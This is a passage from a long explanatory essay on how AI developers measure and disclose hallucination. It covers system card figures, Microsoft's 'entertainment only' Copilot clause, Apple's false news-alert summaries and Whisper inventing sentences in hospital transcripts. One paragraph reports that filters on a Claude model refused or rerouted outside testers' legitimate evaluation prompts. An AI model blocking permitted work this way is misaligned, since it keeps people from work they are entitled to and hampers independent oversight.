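The authors themselves raise a more practical objection, which is that real users almost never state a penalty for wrong answers, even though someone who asks how many people an elevator can hold needs a much more cautious answer than someone curious about an acronym. A model could do very well on open rubrics by following the stated rule and still take too many risks when it has to judge the stakes itself. The authors accept that tests with hidden penalties, matched to the situation, could measure how well a model judges the stakes, but they add that putting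 a number on each kind of harm is difficult.

The scoring also has only three categories. None of them fits an answer like "I would guess 1837, but check", which may be the most helpful response, and a biography with one wrong date is scored the same as one that is false throughout. The 2025 paper argues that three categories are better than two. This defense is limited but fair, since testers can adopt the three categories immediately.

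Web search does not settle the whole dispute, even though OpenAI says some models already score close to 100 percent on SimpleQA. Some questions have no answer that anyone can find, such as the birthday of a person who never published it, and a model that searches and finds nothing must still choose between guessing and abstaining.

The theorem about the first stage of training also has difficulties. The subtitle of *Innovation* (2026), *An almost characterization of hallucination*, refers to an earlier framework by Kalai and his co-author Santosh Vempala, which defines a "fact" as whatever the source documents can contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The 2025 paper largely avoids this problem by allowing errors to be defined as actual falsehoods.

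The theorem is weakest at explaining invented references. It predicts errors on facts that appear only once in the training text, but most titles appear many times because authors and publishers advertise their work. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that references have still been a prominent source of hallucinations. They point out that the theorem sets only a minimum error rate, and suggest that a neural network is a worse place to store titles than a database. That may well be right, but then the birthday argument doesn't account for the best-known kind of hallucination.

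### The card of April 2025

Newer models haven't always hallucinated less. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini showed that both did worse than the older o1 on PersonQA, an internal OpenAI test. The rate for o4-mini was 48 percent, three times that of o1, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more*. o4-mini may have done worse because it was a small, cheap model, but that doesn't explain the result for o3, which was larger.

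OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing such an embarrassing result. The next month it opened a "safety evaluations hub", a web page where it promised to post hallucination rates and other test results regularly. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* pointed out that OpenAI runs those tests itself and chooses which results to share.

By August the GPT-5 models had reversed the rise in hallucination, at least on the tests in their system card. The earlier rise still shows that hallucination does not necessarily fall as models get better at reasoning.

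### What the 2026 cards report

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a short section on hallucinations with a single test. OpenAI took ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model and had Astra answer them. It measured how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra made "substantially fewer" factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the improvement was largest at the fastest settings. The figures appear only in a chart. OpenAI cautions that it chose conversations prone to hallucination, so the rates are much higher than in normal use.

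In a table of alignment results in its launch post, OpenAI lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2 percent and Sol 12.2 percent. The Next Web (2026) reported this as a fall in Astra's "hallucination rate", but the benchmark almost certainly measures only how often a model misstates what it can do. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" and says that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misstate its capabilities, which matches the ratio of the two figures. A model would fail such a test for claiming to have opened a file it can't open, but not for inventing a court case.

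OpenAI gave only relative improvements for GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model earlier in the year. It reported 52.5 percent fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes questions about medicine, law and finance, according to Peters in *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*. That could mean a fall from 20 percent to 9.5 percent or from 2 percent to just under 1 percent, a difference that would matter to a patient deciding whether to check an answer.

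Anthropic's reporting is closer to what Kalai and colleagues recommend, because it separates right, wrong and unsure answers and subtracts the wrong ones. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a walk-through of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for 100Q-Hard, an internal set of difficult questions that the model answered without search. Mythos Preview got 60.1 percent right, was unsure on 12.9 percent and got 27 percent wrong, which is 31 percent of the questions it answered. The older Claude Opus 4.6 got 41 percent right.

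The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 shows why it matters to subtract wrong answers from right ones. Anthropic reports that on closed-book questions this model abstains less often than Mythos 5, gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and has a slightly lower net score. Anthropic could have presented the same result as progress by reporting only accuracy. In the summary of the card for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic is vaguer and describes hallucination as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6.

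Google has disclosed less. Its November 2025 card for Gemini 3 Pro mentions hallucinations once, under known limitations, according to an article on CCStartup. Werth reports in *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns* that Google also declined to disclose how often Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026, hallucinates. Both models came before Gemini 4 Argon, so Google's practice may have changed. Google last updated the Gemini 4 Argon card on 13 October 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*.

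Google does publish accuracy scores. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1 percent on SimpleQA Verified, up from 54.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also scored 68.8 percent on FACTS, Google's own suite, on which no model reached 70 percent. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) defines the FACTS score as the average accuracy on four kinds of task: sticking to a supplied document, answering questions about images, recalling facts, and using search.

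An accuracy score doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. Gemini 3 Pro probably gave a wrong answer to almost every question it didn't get right. According to CCStartup, it declined to answer less often than GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro on the search part of FACTS. The accuracy and net scores reported by Kalai and colleagues also imply that it got about 28 percent of the original SimpleQA wrong and abstained on only about 1 percent.

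| Model | Test and conditions | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | SimpleQA Verified, recall of short facts | 72.1% right; wrong answers not separated from abstentions | December 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100Q-Hard, no search | 60.1% right, 27% wrong, 12.9% unsure | First half of 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | OpenAI's high-stakes prompts | 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant | 2026 |
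| Gemini 3.5 Flash | None disclosed | Google declined to give a rate | May 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic's summary assessment | "Markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6 | 2026 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Closed-book questions | More right and more wrong answers than Mythos 5; net score slightly lower | 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | ChatGPT conversations with user-flagged errors | "Substantially fewer" errors than GPT-5.6 Sol; figures in a chart | September 2026 |
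| GPT-6 Astra | Internal benchmark, apparently of claims about its own abilities | 4.2%, against 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 |

### Whether the figures can be compared

Readers can't use this table to rank the three companies, because OpenAI tests on its users' conversations, Anthropic tests on a private set of questions, and outsiders can't rerun either test on a competitor's model. The choice of test can easily affect the error rate more than the choice of model does. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reports a 2025 rate of 1.4 percent for GPT-5, from a test in which the company Vectara counted summaries that strayed from a supplied document. On SimpleQA, the figures from Kalai and colleagues imply that GPT-5 got about 44 percent of the questions wrong. Both figures can be correct, so a company could advertise the lower one without misreporting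 its results.

Comparing releases from one company is safer, provided that both models appear in the same card. OpenAI tested Astra and Sol on the same conversations, so the direction of the change is fairly believable, but its size is less so. Earlier models had already failed in these conversations, and a new model will tend to do better on them even if it is no better overall. OpenAI makes much the same point elsewhere in the card about attacks designed to get past the safety training of older models. The size of this bias in Astra's favor depends on how many of the flagged errors were Sol's, which OpenAI doesn't state.

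Comparing figures from different cards is much riskier. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 card that it tests recent versions of its earlier models, so their scores may differ from those it first published. In the Astra card, it warns that scores from older cards are generally not directly comparable, because the data, graders and policies keep changing. The amount of reasoning also varies. For an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which most users get, and capability tests at the highest. In the Astra launch post, it gave each model's best score at any setting.

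The tests have also changed. The hallucination section of the Astra card doesn't include SimpleQA, LongFact, FActScore or PersonQA. OpenAI may have a good reason, since a test on which some models score nearly 100 percent no longer distinguishes them. It gave that reason in the same card for dropping two older security tests, but gave none for dropping the hallucination tests. As a result, readers can't use the cards to measure the total improvement from o3 in 2025 to Astra in 2026. They can see only that gpt-5-thinking beat o3 on one set of tests and that Astra beat Sol on another. Rerunning even one old test on each new model would let readers compare them all, with little extra work for OpenAI.

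Independent testers can put every company's models through the same questions. Live in the Future lists hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience of 86 percent for GPT-5.5, 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Each rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right, rather than among all questions. GPT-5.5 got 57 percent of the questions right but rarely declined to answer the rest, so it gave about 37 wrong answers per 100 questions. Users could not have learned this from OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5.5 Instant had halved hallucinated claims on some prompts. The two results don't conflict, because the tests and the versions of the model differ.

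In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) found major accuracy problems in 20 percent of the AI responses it tested, while OpenAI reported major errors in 4.8 percent of gpt-5-thinking's responses on ChatGPT traffic. Some of the gap comes from different definitions of a major error, but the EBU's journalists chose the questions and graded the answers themselves, which gives an outside check that no developer's system card can offer.

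Access for outside testing has become harder to get. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several organizations reported in 2026 that they couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, because Anthropic's filters refused some of their test prompts and sent others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. Some testers therefore withheld their private questions, since a test loses its value once the developer has the questions.

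## Microsoft Copilot's "entertainment purposes only" clause

Microsoft offers AI assistants under the name Copilot, ranging from a free chatbot to a business product that costs $30 per user per month. They run on models from OpenAI, Microsoft and other developers. In spring 2026, the "entertainment purposes only" clause in the consumer version's terms of use became news, five months after it took effect.

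### What the terms contained

In its Copilot terms effective 24 October 2025, Microsoft (2025) wrote under the heading "Important Disclosures & Warnings" that "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only." It added that Copilot can make mistakes and may not work as intended, and told users not to rely on it for "important advice" and to use it at their own risk.

In the same list, Microsoft refused to give any warranty about Copilot. For example, it couldn't promise that an answer wouldn't defame someone. Users also agreed to indemnify Microsoft, which means covering its losses and legal fees if their use of Copilot led to a claim. Under the terms, a user who posted a false accusation generated by Copilot would have to pay those costs if the victim sued Microsoft.

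In August 2024 Copilot falsely described Martin Bernklau, a German court reporter, as a convicted child abuser and fraudster, apparently mixing him up with the defendants he had written about, and gave out his home address. Microsoft blocked queries about him after a data protection complaint, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft calls Copilot ‘entertainment only’ while charging $30 a month for it* (2026). A warning protects someone like Bernklau only if the people looking him up take it seriously.

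Earlier in the same terms, Microsoft gave much better advice, explaining why errors are hard to spot and what to do about them. It warned that answers can "seem convincing" and still be wrong or incomplete, and told users to "check the information you get from Copilot before you make decisions or act". This advice assumes that people will use Copilot to make decisions, which is hard to reconcile with saying it is for entertainment only. The same is true of two other additions in the October update, the rules for shopping through Copilot and for "Actions", the tasks it carries out on a user's behalf.

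### Which Copilot the clause covered

The terms covered the Copilot apps and websites, and conversations with Copilot through other apps. They didn't cover Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for Word, Excel and other office software, unless a particular app or service stated that they did. Office Watch's *Microsoft Calls Copilot “Entertainment Only” While Selling It as a Productivity Tool* explained that business customers have separate contracts.

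The Next Web's headline is therefore misleading. The $30 price is for the business product, which the clause did not cover, as the article acknowledges. Microsoft did also sell paid consumer versions, so it was charging some customers for a product that its terms described as being for "entertainment purposes only".

Microsoft made this an easy mistake. It titled the document "Microsoft Copilot Terms of Use", and Thurrott's *Are You Not Entertained?* counted more than 100 Microsoft products and services carrying the Copilot name. Someone using Copilot in Word at home would have had trouble working out which rules applied. The terms covered conversations through "other Microsoft apps" but excluded Microsoft 365 Copilot apps, and they stated that home subscriptions to Microsoft 365 have a separate license. If the documents conflicted, the Copilot terms took priority.

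### How it became news

Reddit users spotted the clause first, according to Windows Latest (2026). By 31 March 2026 it had reached Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where a post by the user lpcvoid received 410 points in eight hours. On 3 April the technology site Android Authority covered the clause in *Microsoft put the same disclaimer on Copilot that a psychic uses* (2026), and it trended on social media over the following weekend.

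The joke worked because Microsoft had spent years promoting Copilot for work. It had advertised Copilot as an "AI companion" for people using Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had described using it in his daily work. The timing was also bad, because Microsoft's shares had just had their worst quarter since 2008 and the company had announced in March that it would cut back some AI features in Windows after users complained.

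Many users distrusted Copilot's answers well before the clause drew publicity. The Next Web cites surveys by Recon Analytics, which scores products by subtracting the share of unhappy users from the share of enthusiastic ones. Copilot's accuracy score fell from −3.5 in July 2025 to −24.1 in September, and had recovered only to −19.8 by January. Among people who had stopped using Copilot, 44.2 percent gave distrust of its answers as their main reason. The clause can't have caused the fall, because the October terms had not yet taken effect. More likely, users had seen Copilot get things wrong. The surveys ended before the publicity in April, so they can't show whether it lowered trust further.

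### Microsoft's explanation

Microsoft told the magazine PCMag, and then Windows Latest, that the phrase was "legacy language" from when Copilot launched as a "search companion service in Bing". Microsoft said the phrase no longer reflected how people used Copilot and would change "with our next update".

The phrase does date back to February 2023, when the first version of Microsoft's *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms* described the services as "for entertainment purposes". But Gizmodo's *Microsoft Says You Should Take Copilot Seriously but Not Literally* pointed out that Microsoft rewrote the sentence in October 2025, when it could no longer plausibly regard Copilot as a toy. The rewrite added the word "only". Microsoft's summary of that update described the new terms as "clearer and simpler", so someone at the company had presumably read them closely.

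Gizmodo found this a little suspicious, but the old terms were stricter in other ways. In them, Microsoft told users not to rely on the services at all, and not to use them for "advice of any kind". The 2025 terms ruled out only "important advice". The warning became milder overall in October, but its first sentence, which was the part people shared, became blunter.

A bigger problem for Microsoft's explanation is that the last version of the terms before the rewrite expressly applied to Copilot in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook.com, in a section for subscribers to Copilot Pro, a paid consumer plan. Microsoft had therefore already extended the entertainment wording from a search companion to tools for writing documents and presentations. The wording didn't suit a search companion very well either, since people mostly use search engines to find information.

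### What replaced the clause

No replacement wording has surfaced as of early December 2026, so it is unclear whether Microsoft has kept its promise. The clause was still on Microsoft's website on 10 April, according to Windows Latest. A May copy of Microsoft's archive of past terms did not yet include the October 2025 version, which suggests that version was still in force then.

Later documents don't settle the question. In August, a Microsoft support page still said that the Copilot Terms of Use applied to people with personal accounts, but it didn't repeat the terms. Microsoft also updated its Services Agreement, the general contract for its consumer products, effective 30 September. Microsoft's summary of the changes (2026) says that it renamed the Copilot section and clarified which versions of Copilot the agreement covers. The summary doesn't mention the entertainment clause, but that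 clause was in a separate document. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, found that the agreement now links to Copilot terms on Microsoft's own site instead of Bing's. Its description is machine-written and doesn't include the text of those terms.

The question has become more important because Microsoft is merging the two products that the terms kept separate. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft began moving a small group of users to a combined app in August, with plans for a "super app" that can chat, write code and act on its own. Microsoft says people can sign in to the new app with a personal account, a work account or both, and that it keeps the data in the two accounts separate. The accounts also have separate contracts, so if the clause is still in force, it applies when someone switches from a work account to a personal one within the app.

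### The Transparency Note

On 18 August, the day Microsoft began updating personal accounts, it published a new version of its Transparency Note for people who use Copilot with a personal account. Microsoft's Transparency Notes explain to the public how its AI products work and where they fall short. This one introduces Copilot as a way to get "from idea to finished work" (Microsoft, 2026) and lists eleven intended uses. One is writing poems, jokes and stories, and the others include research, studying, shopping and sending email.

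Microsoft is also franker about hallucination in the note than it was in the clause. It warns that Copilot could "fabricate content that might sound reasonable but is factually inaccurate", and that even when Copilot draws on "high-authority web data", it might misrepresent what it found. Users often miss this second danger, because a link to a respectable website makes an answer look as if someone has checked it. Microsoft encourages users to double-check facts before acting on them, and points out that they can follow the links to the sources.

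| Date | Document | How Microsoft describes the product | When users may rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Bing chatbot terms | "for entertainment purposes" | Never, and not for "advice of any kind" |
| October 2025 | Copilot terms, list of warnings | "for entertainment purposes only" | Not for "important advice" |
| October 2025 | Copilot terms, section on use | "an AI-powered conversational service" | After checking the information |
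| August 2026 | Transparency Note | Helps users get "from idea to finished work" | After reviewing the content |

The note doesn't give an error rate. Microsoft acknowledges that developers often define an AI system's performance by its accuracy, but argues that Copilot needs a more flexible definition because two people can disagree about how useful the same answer is. Under Microsoft's definition, Copilot performs well if it "performs as users expect".

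This definition makes sense for a birthday poem, but it doesn't work for facts. Users can reasonably disagree about whether an answer about a court case is useful, but whether the case exists is a matter of fact. A hallucination can also meet a user's expectations. Steven Schwartz, the New York lawyer who filed ChatGPT's invented cases, expected a list of court decisions and got what looked like one. By Microsoft's definition, the system would have performed well until opposing lawyers tried to find the cases.

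Microsoft evidently has some figures, because in the note it describes tests for "ungrounded content", meaning roughly statements that the sources don't support. Human annotators or language models score the results, and Microsoft updates the tests whenever the product changes. It could publish a rate from these tests, with the same caveats that OpenAI and Anthropic attach to theirs. Users would then know how often to expect the errors, which the note already describes well.

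### Caution or contradiction

One innocent explanation is that a lawyer wrote a cautious sentence for an untested chatbot in 2023, and later drafters kept it because nobody gets into trouble for leaving a disclaimer in. Most legal analysts took roughly this view, according to The Next Web. Other companies' terms also contain broad warnings. ITPro's *'That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today'* noted that OpenAI and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, both ask users not to treat output as their only source of truth or as professional advice. A Hacker News commenter found that Anthropic's consumer terms, when opened from Europe, ruled out commercial use even for subscribers to its paid Pro plan.

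But the comparison with OpenAI and xAI helps Microsoft less than it seems to. Workers can follow advice not to make a chatbot their *only* source, so a company can give that advice and still sell the chatbot for work. Nobody can follow an "entertainment only" rule while using Copilot for the research and email that Microsoft recommends. Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer* misses this difference when it treats the clause as consistent with OpenAI's terms.

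Critics drew the harsher conclusion that Microsoft wanted customers to rely on Copilot when choosing a product, but to have no grounds for relying on it when something went wrong. Gizmodo accused the company of having its cake and eating it too. Microsoft partly conceded the point by admitting that the wording didn't match how people used the product. It also can't easily dismiss the terms as legal language never meant to inform anyone, because it describes them in the Transparency Note as "a reference for users to learn about Copilot".

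The innocent explanation of how the sentence survived is probably right, and the critics are right that the sentence contradicted the advertising. It is still unclear whether Microsoft kept it for legal protection. Drafts and emails from the October 2025 rewrite would be the best evidence. "Legacy language" is a fair description if the drafters carried the phrase over without discussing it, but not if someone proposed deleting it and the lawyers refused. A court filing in which Microsoft used the clause against a customer who had relied on Copilot would also be strong evidence against the company's account.

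The replacement text would also be informative, because Microsoft has many other contractual protections. Under the Services Agreement in force since 30 September, which ConductAtlas quotes, a customer can recover at most one month's fee, or $10 if the service is free. How far such terms hold up in court is a separate matter. If Microsoft deletes the word "entertainment" and changes nothing else, it probably never thought it needed the word. If it adds a new restriction in its place, it probably relied on the old one for some protection.

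Error rates for the consumer and business versions would also help explain the difference in wording. If the consumer version hallucinates much more often, the stronger warning had some basis in accuracy. If the two are about equally accurate, the wording probably differs because large companies can negotiate their contracts, while consumers can only accept the terms offered.

None of that evidence would show how the clause affected users. To test this, researchers could show some people an advertisement for Copilot, others the terms, and others both, then give everyone a task in which some of Copilot's answers are wrong. If people who saw both checked no more answers than people who saw only the advertisement, the marketing would have canceled out the warning. Microsoft could also check its web logs to see how many Copilot users had opened the terms before Reddit users noticed the clause.

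## Apple's news summaries and Whisper in hospitals

In late 2024, Apple began using AI to condense stacks of iPhone notifications into a line or two on the lock screen. It gave users less warning than Microsoft had given with the entertainment clause in its terms. The caution in Settings read "Summary accuracy may vary based on content", according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.1 Beta Now Offers Notification Summaries for All Apps* (2024), which described a test version from that August. A user could reasonably take this to mean that some summaries would leave out a detail. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, was franker in an interview with the Washington Post. He said he wasn't 100 percent confident that Apple Intelligence, the company's set of AI features, would never hallucinate, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Whisper model is reportedly 'hallucinating' in high-risk situations*.

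### The false headlines

Apple Intelligence reached the UK in December 2024. That week, some iPhones displayed an alert from the BBC News app that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the suspect in the murder of the health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*. The same alert accurately summarized stories about Syria and South Korea, which probably made the false item easier to believe.

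The New York Times had apparently had the same problem three weeks earlier. On 21 November a summary of its alerts read "Netanyahu arrested", when the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. (A ProPublica journalist drew attention to the screenshot, which the BBC couldn't verify.)

Willison (2024) understood that a small model running on the phone wrote the summaries. He argued that leaving headlines to a language model without human review was irresponsible. Each phone wrote its own summary of the alerts that had piled up, so no editor at Apple or the BBC could see the summary before the reader did.

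On 3 January 2025, Apple's summaries of BBC alerts wrongly reported that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, hours before the final, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. According to AppleInsider, Apple had confused Nadal with a Brazilian player, Joao Lucas Reis da Silva.

Apple finally answered the BBC on 6 January. It said the summaries were optional and still in beta testing, and promised an update within weeks to make clear when Apple Intelligence had written the text. Vincent Berthier of Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, criticised the response in BBC News' *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts*: "It just transfers the responsibility to users."

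Apple's summaries then got a Washington Post story wrong too, and Apple suspended them for all news and entertainment apps on 16 January. BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* called this a rare U-turn. The change reached the public on 27 January with iOS 18.3. For all other apps, Apple put the summaries in italics and added a warning in Settings that the feature was in beta and could make errors, according to MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025).

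### What the BBC's name does to a careful reader

Suppose a BBC reader knows about hallucination and double-checks everything she gets from ChatGPT. On her phone, she sees the line about Mangione next to the BBC's logo. Her skepticism about AI doesn't help her, because she has no reason to think she is reading AI output. If she has any doubts, they will be about whether the BBC gets this kind of story right, and it usually does.

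According to heise online's *Confusing AI summaries*, the only sign of Apple's involvement in the news summaries in December 2024 was an icon showing an arrow with two lines of text. The icon could have corrected a reader's misunderstanding only if the reader already knew what it meant.

A label in words would solve that part of the problem, but she still couldn't tell whether the sentence was true. The word "summarized" suggests that the BBC supplied the facts and Apple only shortened them. In the Mangione alert, the shortening is what introduced the falsehood. Nothing in the sentence gave it away either, since the event was perfectly possible. (The Nadal alert was easier to catch, because it called him Brazilian.)

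She could open the stack and read the original headlines, but the summary was supposed to save her that effort. One commenter under the January MacRumors article had turned the feature off because it left critical information out of its message summaries and the commenter "ended up reading the messages" anyway.

Apple's mistakes also damaged the BBC's reputation, whereas Air Canada damaged its own when its chatbot misinformed a passenger. In BBC research that the EBU and BBC described in October 2025, 42 percent of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. People were only predicting their own reactions, but the finding gives publishers a good reason to complain. The same research found that just over a third of UK adults completely trust AI to summarize information accurately.

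### The terms of return

Apple brought the news summaries back in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025, and for everyone that September. The set-up screen now had a warning in red: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." According to AppleInsider, news and entertainment was the only category with a warning. 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26* showed that each news summary also carried the line "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", and that users got a one-time prompt to continue or turn the summaries off.

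(Apple had already put a version of the red sentence into the set-up screen in January, according to Sellers (2025). By then it was switching off the headline summaries, although users could sign up for their return.)

| When | On the summary itself | In set-up, Settings or the manual |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024, test version | An icon, at least by December | "Summary accuracy may vary based on content" |
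| January 2025 | Icon and italics; no news summaries | Beta feature, may contain errors |
| September 2025 | For news, italics and "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" | For news, a red warning that the meaning may change |
| 2026, iOS 27 manual | | No mention of errors |

The red warning is better than most general warnings because it describes the actual fault and tells users what to do. But they see it during setup, perhaps months before a false headline arrives, and the label they see every day doesn't mention errors.

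Apple also added the label only to news summaries. Summaries of private chats appear in italics with no explanation, though errors in them can be just as frightening. heise online mentions one that misreported a hard hike as a suicide. The BBC could embarrass Apple into a change, but someone whose text message is summarized wrongly doesn't have the same public reach. The page on summaries in Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27 explains how to turn them on and doesn't warn that they can be wrong.

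The summaries may well have improved. In 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new*, Ryan Christoffel wrote that he had noticed about one wrong summary a week in iOS 18 but couldn't recall any since the feature returned. He also found no reports of new scandals. The first point rests on one person's memory after a month of public use. The lack of reports may carry more weight, because many more people had suitable phones by then and publishers were presumably watching.

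AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested Apple's on-device model on 900 deliberately ambiguous social scenarios. In 15 percent of cases, the summary invented an association that the text didn't support, compared with 6 percent for a Google model one-third the size. The scenarios were designed to provoke this error, so the rate for ordinary alerts should be much lower, but Apple's model evidently still adds information that isn't in the text.

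### Whisper's model card

Apple made the model, the phone and the alert, so it could choose where to put a warning. OpenAI gave up most of its control over how users are warned about Whisper, its speech-to-text model, by releasing it in 2022 for anyone to download and build into a product.

OpenAI published a model card for Whisper, similar to a system card but shorter. According to Data Phoenix, the card acknowledges that Whisper tends to hallucinate and recommends against using it in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts". But OpenAI also promoted Whisper as approaching "human level robustness and accuracy", as Burke and Schellmann (2024) pointed out in their Associated Press (AP) investigation, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*.

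Whisper can add whole sentences that nobody said, a less familiar error than turning "fifteen" into "fifty". It learned from 680,000 hours of audio with matching text, and it writes a transcript piece by piece, using both the sound and the words it has already written. During a pause or background noise, the sound provides little information, but Whisper can still continue with words that would plausibly come next. Language Log's *Psychotic Whisper* adds that a system that goes straight from sound to letters has no separate dictionary or other linguistic rules to limit its output. This explanation is probably right in outline, although researchers told the AP that they weren't certain of the cause.

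### What Koenecke and colleagues measured

Allison Koenecke of Cornell University, Mona Sloane of the University of Virginia and their co-authors presented the best-known study of the problem at a 2024 computing conference on fairness and accountability. They ran more than 13,000 short clips through Whisper and looked for phrases or sentences that appear nowhere in the audio. The clips came from AphasiaBank, a research collection with recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers compared these speakers with a control group.

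About 1 percent of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences, and 38 percent of these hallucinations were harmful, according to the summary in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026). The harmful ones added violence, made up associations, or implied false authority. The AP reports 187 hallucinations in total, so about 70 were harmful.

In one clip the speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added that the boy had "killed a number of people". Another speaker mentioned two girls and a lady, and Whisper added that they were Black. In a third transcript it invented a medication called "hyperactivated antibiotics".

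Hallucinations were more common in recordings with long pauses, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). People with aphasia often pause for a long time to find a word, so Whisper is more likely to invent words for people who already struggle to make themselves understood. Medical visits also include many pauses, such as when a doctor listens to a patient's chest.

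One percent sounds low next to what developers told the AP. A University of Michigan researcher studying public meetings found hallucinations in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected, and another developer found them in nearly all of his 26,000. Much of the gap may come from length. In the study, the chance of a hallucination was about 187 in 13,000, or 1.4 percent per clip. If a recording is as long as 100 clips and each stretch carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one hallucination is

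1 − (1 − 0.014)^100 ≈ 0.76

or about three in four. A rate per clip therefore badly understates the risk for a whole conversation, though the real risk also depends on the speakers and the sound quality.

### Whisper in the consulting room

The AP reported that by October 2024 a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla was in use at 40 health systems and by more than 30,000 clinicians. Children's Hospital Los Angeles and Minnesota's Mankato Clinic were among the users. The tool transcribes the conversation between doctor and patient and summarizes it for the medical record. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million visits.

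Nabla told the AP that it knew Whisper could hallucinate and was working on the problem. It had trained its version further on medical language and required clinicians to edit and approve each note, though it said this requirement could change. It also erased the original audio for what its chief technology officer, Martin Raison, called "data safety reasons".

Erasing the audio undermines the doctor's review of the note, because she can compare it only with her memory of the visit. She would notice "hyperactivated antibiotics", but she might miss an invented sentence about a week of headaches, especially after seeing twenty patients. "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth," said William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer.

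In Nabla's defense, recordings of medical visits are highly sensitive, and doctors who write their own notes also forget and misremember things. The AP didn't document any patient harmed by a false transcript, but confidentiality makes such cases hard to find. Koenecke and her co-authors tested Whisper itself on different speakers, so their study doesn't give an error rate for Nabla's product. Nabla's rate could be much lower, but outsiders can't check it once the audio is deleted.

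OpenAI told the AP that it was continually studying how to reduce hallucinations and appreciated the findings. Fox quotes a fuller answer the company gave Healthcare IT News in *OpenAI's general purpose speech recognition model is flawed, researchers say*. OpenAI's policies prohibit certain high-stakes uses for customers who use Whisper through its own servers, but the model card only makes recommendations to those who download the model. Nabla had modified the model, which suggests that it was using the downloadable version and was therefore covered by the recommendations rather than the prohibitions.

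### Whisper since 2024

Researchers have since made a lot of progress on one part of the problem, the text that Whisper produces when nobody is speaking. These errors are easy to measure because the correct transcript is blank. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) proposes a simple remedy, which is to list the phrases Whisper most often invents so that software can delete them. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a method that cuts such hallucinations by more than 80 percent without worsening the transcription of real speech.

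Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found patterns in the model's internal activity that go with hallucination and adjusted them. The share of non-speech recordings for which the large-v3 version invented text fell from 87 to 27 percent, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. (An earlier study had put the starting rate for the same version at 40 percent, so results for Whisper depend on the test as much as results for chatbots do.)

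These remedies help patients only if the companies that sell Whisper-based products install them, and they don't directly address sentences that Whisper adds to real speech. *Calm-Whisper* suggests that reviewers can recognize and remove most of those sentences, which seems optimistic for a clinic that has no recording to check.

Whisper is also still widely used. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, from September 2026, describes it as "what is running", whatever the leaderboards show, and warns that newer models trained on its transcripts can inherit its defects.

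### Late at Apple, lost on the way from OpenAI

Apple gave a clear warning only after publishers had made the errors public, but it could then change every supported phone with a software update. OpenAI's warning was already available when hospitals adopted Whisper, and it was more candid than anything Apple wrote. But OpenAI put the warning on a page for programmers, which patients and most clinicians had no reason to visit, and relied on other companies to pass it on.

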